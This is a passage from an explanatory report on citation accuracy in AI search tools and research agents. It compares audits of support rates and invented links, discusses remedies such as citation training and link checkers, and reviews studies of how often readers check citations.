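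The test measured whether a tool could identify where a text came from, while the other audits measure whether a source supports a statement, so the 60% is not an error rate for citations in ordinary answers. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools from their pages. The tools could reasonably have declined to answer in those cases, but most guessed.

### Research agents

In their August 2025 audit, Venkit and colleagues also checked the citations of commercial research assistants on 303 questions. The cited source supported the statement in 79.1% of citations from GPT-5's deep research mode and 31.4% from its ordinary web search. Perplexity's research mode scored 58.0% on the same measure, yet 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. Those two figures are hard to reconcile. A language model judged whether sources supported the statements, and its judgments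 agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.62).

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, separated three questions that a single score would mix together: whether the link works, whether the page is on the right topic, and whether it supports the statement. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed each test for six of the models:

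| Model | Link works | Right topic | Supports the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

At least 46% of the citations from GPT-5.4 led to a page that was on the right topic but didn't support the statement. A reader who only glances at the page would probably miss this.

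The scoring rules may make support look worse than it is. A program applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage of a report, and a language model then compares each statement with one cited page at a time. A statement that needs two source passages together, like the one about Ada Holm's training, would fail both comparisons. Each model may also have answered only 30 questions. Onweller and colleagues describe 130, but the share of reports each model completed is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Developers have since released stronger models.

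More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much information to keep track of. Support may also have fallen because longer searches lead to more statements that combine several pages, which the study's scoring tends to reject.

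In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which citations go wrong. They used 20 research tasks to study three open-source systems in which separate agents search, take notes and write the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets copied from single pages had lost important context, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes contained a mistake. If the notes lose a citation or change a fact, the writing agent cannot recover the original.

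Even so, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports came from the main agent, which writes the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its input didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source or using information that came without one. Hirsch and colleagues then told the main agent to avoid uncited information and gave it the original snippets instead of notes. These changes raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7, without retraining any model.

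### Which failures training can address

A citation can fail for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Problem | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds the wrong page | A page about another bridge | Better search, and training to ignore irrelevant pages |
| The link is dead or invented | An address that leads to an error page | A program that checks links |
| The page doesn't support the statement | "The longest in the country", citing "a long bridge for its time" | Citation training |
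| The page is unreliable | A brochure with the wrong opening date | Better selection of sources |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation to the passage to the reliability of the source.

Citation training works best when the model has the right page but misstates it, because the training examples and rewards are based on whether statements match the passages. It can also help when the search finds the wrong page. Trust-Align, for instance, trains a model to refuse if the passages don't contain the answer. Finding the right page still takes a better search engine or a model trained to search.

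Dead and invented links are easier to fix with software. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten models and research agents and found that between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed. To identify invented links, they searched for the pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. Between 3% and 13% of the links failed and had no archived copy, which suggests that the pages never existed, although the archive is incomplete. In an example from *ReportBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system for counting bus passengers and cited a plausible web address that did not lead to a page.

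Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link checker and had them answer 435 questions. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked it. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the checker had already rejected. The audit by Onweller and colleagues shows that a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

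Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources had little to do with how well they supported its claims, so rewarding a model for citing pages that support its claims wouldn't necessarily lead it to cite more reliable ones.

The two audits of AI Overviews differ on the quality of the cited sources mainly because they compared them with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues found the cited sites more credible than Google's first page of results as a whole (0.73 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but slightly less credible than the top three results. Agnoli and colleagues found the cited pages slightly worse than the top five results on four of six quality criteria.

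In the statements these audits quote, developers describe features and aims rather than measured error rates. Google says that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language models might, because they draw on search results. OpenAI told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate. Onweller and colleagues mention that Anthropic offers developers a service that gives the exact location of the cited text in a document.

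### Whether readers check citations

Citations can protect readers from errors only if someone checks them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly showed participants zero, one or five citations, which were either search results for the answer or links taken from other participants' questions.

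Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants read a source for at most 193 answers. The answers were no more than three sentences long, and participants faced no consequences if one was wrong. People may check more carefully when a mistake would affect them.

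Participants gave higher trust ratings to answers with citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect was small, as the published test statistic implies that the number of citations explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The test also overstates how certain the effect is, because it treated all the ratings as independent although each participant gave about ten.

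Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones. The increase seems to depend on readers not checking the citations. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations participants had checked and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who checked a citation also trusted the answer less on average, but they may have checked it because they already had doubts.

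These results fit the warning in *WebGPT* that citations could make readers rely too much on an answer. If irrelevant links raise trust and readers check the citations in one answer in ten, a product can gain trust by adding citations even if they are inaccurate.

Evidence from real searches is less direct. Agnoli and colleagues, citing a Pew Research Center analysis, say that people rarely check AI Overviews against their sources. Xu and colleagues describe a randomised field experiment in which overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. This suggests that many people stop at the summary, though the figure doesn't measure how often they opened the pages cited in the overviews.

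### Quotes compared with links

An exact quote should be quicker to check than a link because the reader doesn't have to search the page for the evidence, but research supporting this is limited. In the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, people checked sentences much faster against short extracts than against whole documents. But they were assigned to check each sentence, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary readers would check more often if they saw quotes. The two citation methods also produced different answers, and the study didn't measure how many errors people missed with each.

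GopherCite's raters rejected nearly all correct answers that came with a random sentence as evidence, whereas random links still raised participants' trust in the study by Ding and colleagues. This may mean that people notice irrelevant evidence when they see it directly, but GopherCite's raters were also told to judge the evidence.

Quotes could make checking faster, but also less accurate if they leave out context that a reader would have noticed on the full page. A fair test would show people the same answers with either links or quotes, include some unsupported statements, and measure how often people check, how long they take and how many errors they find.
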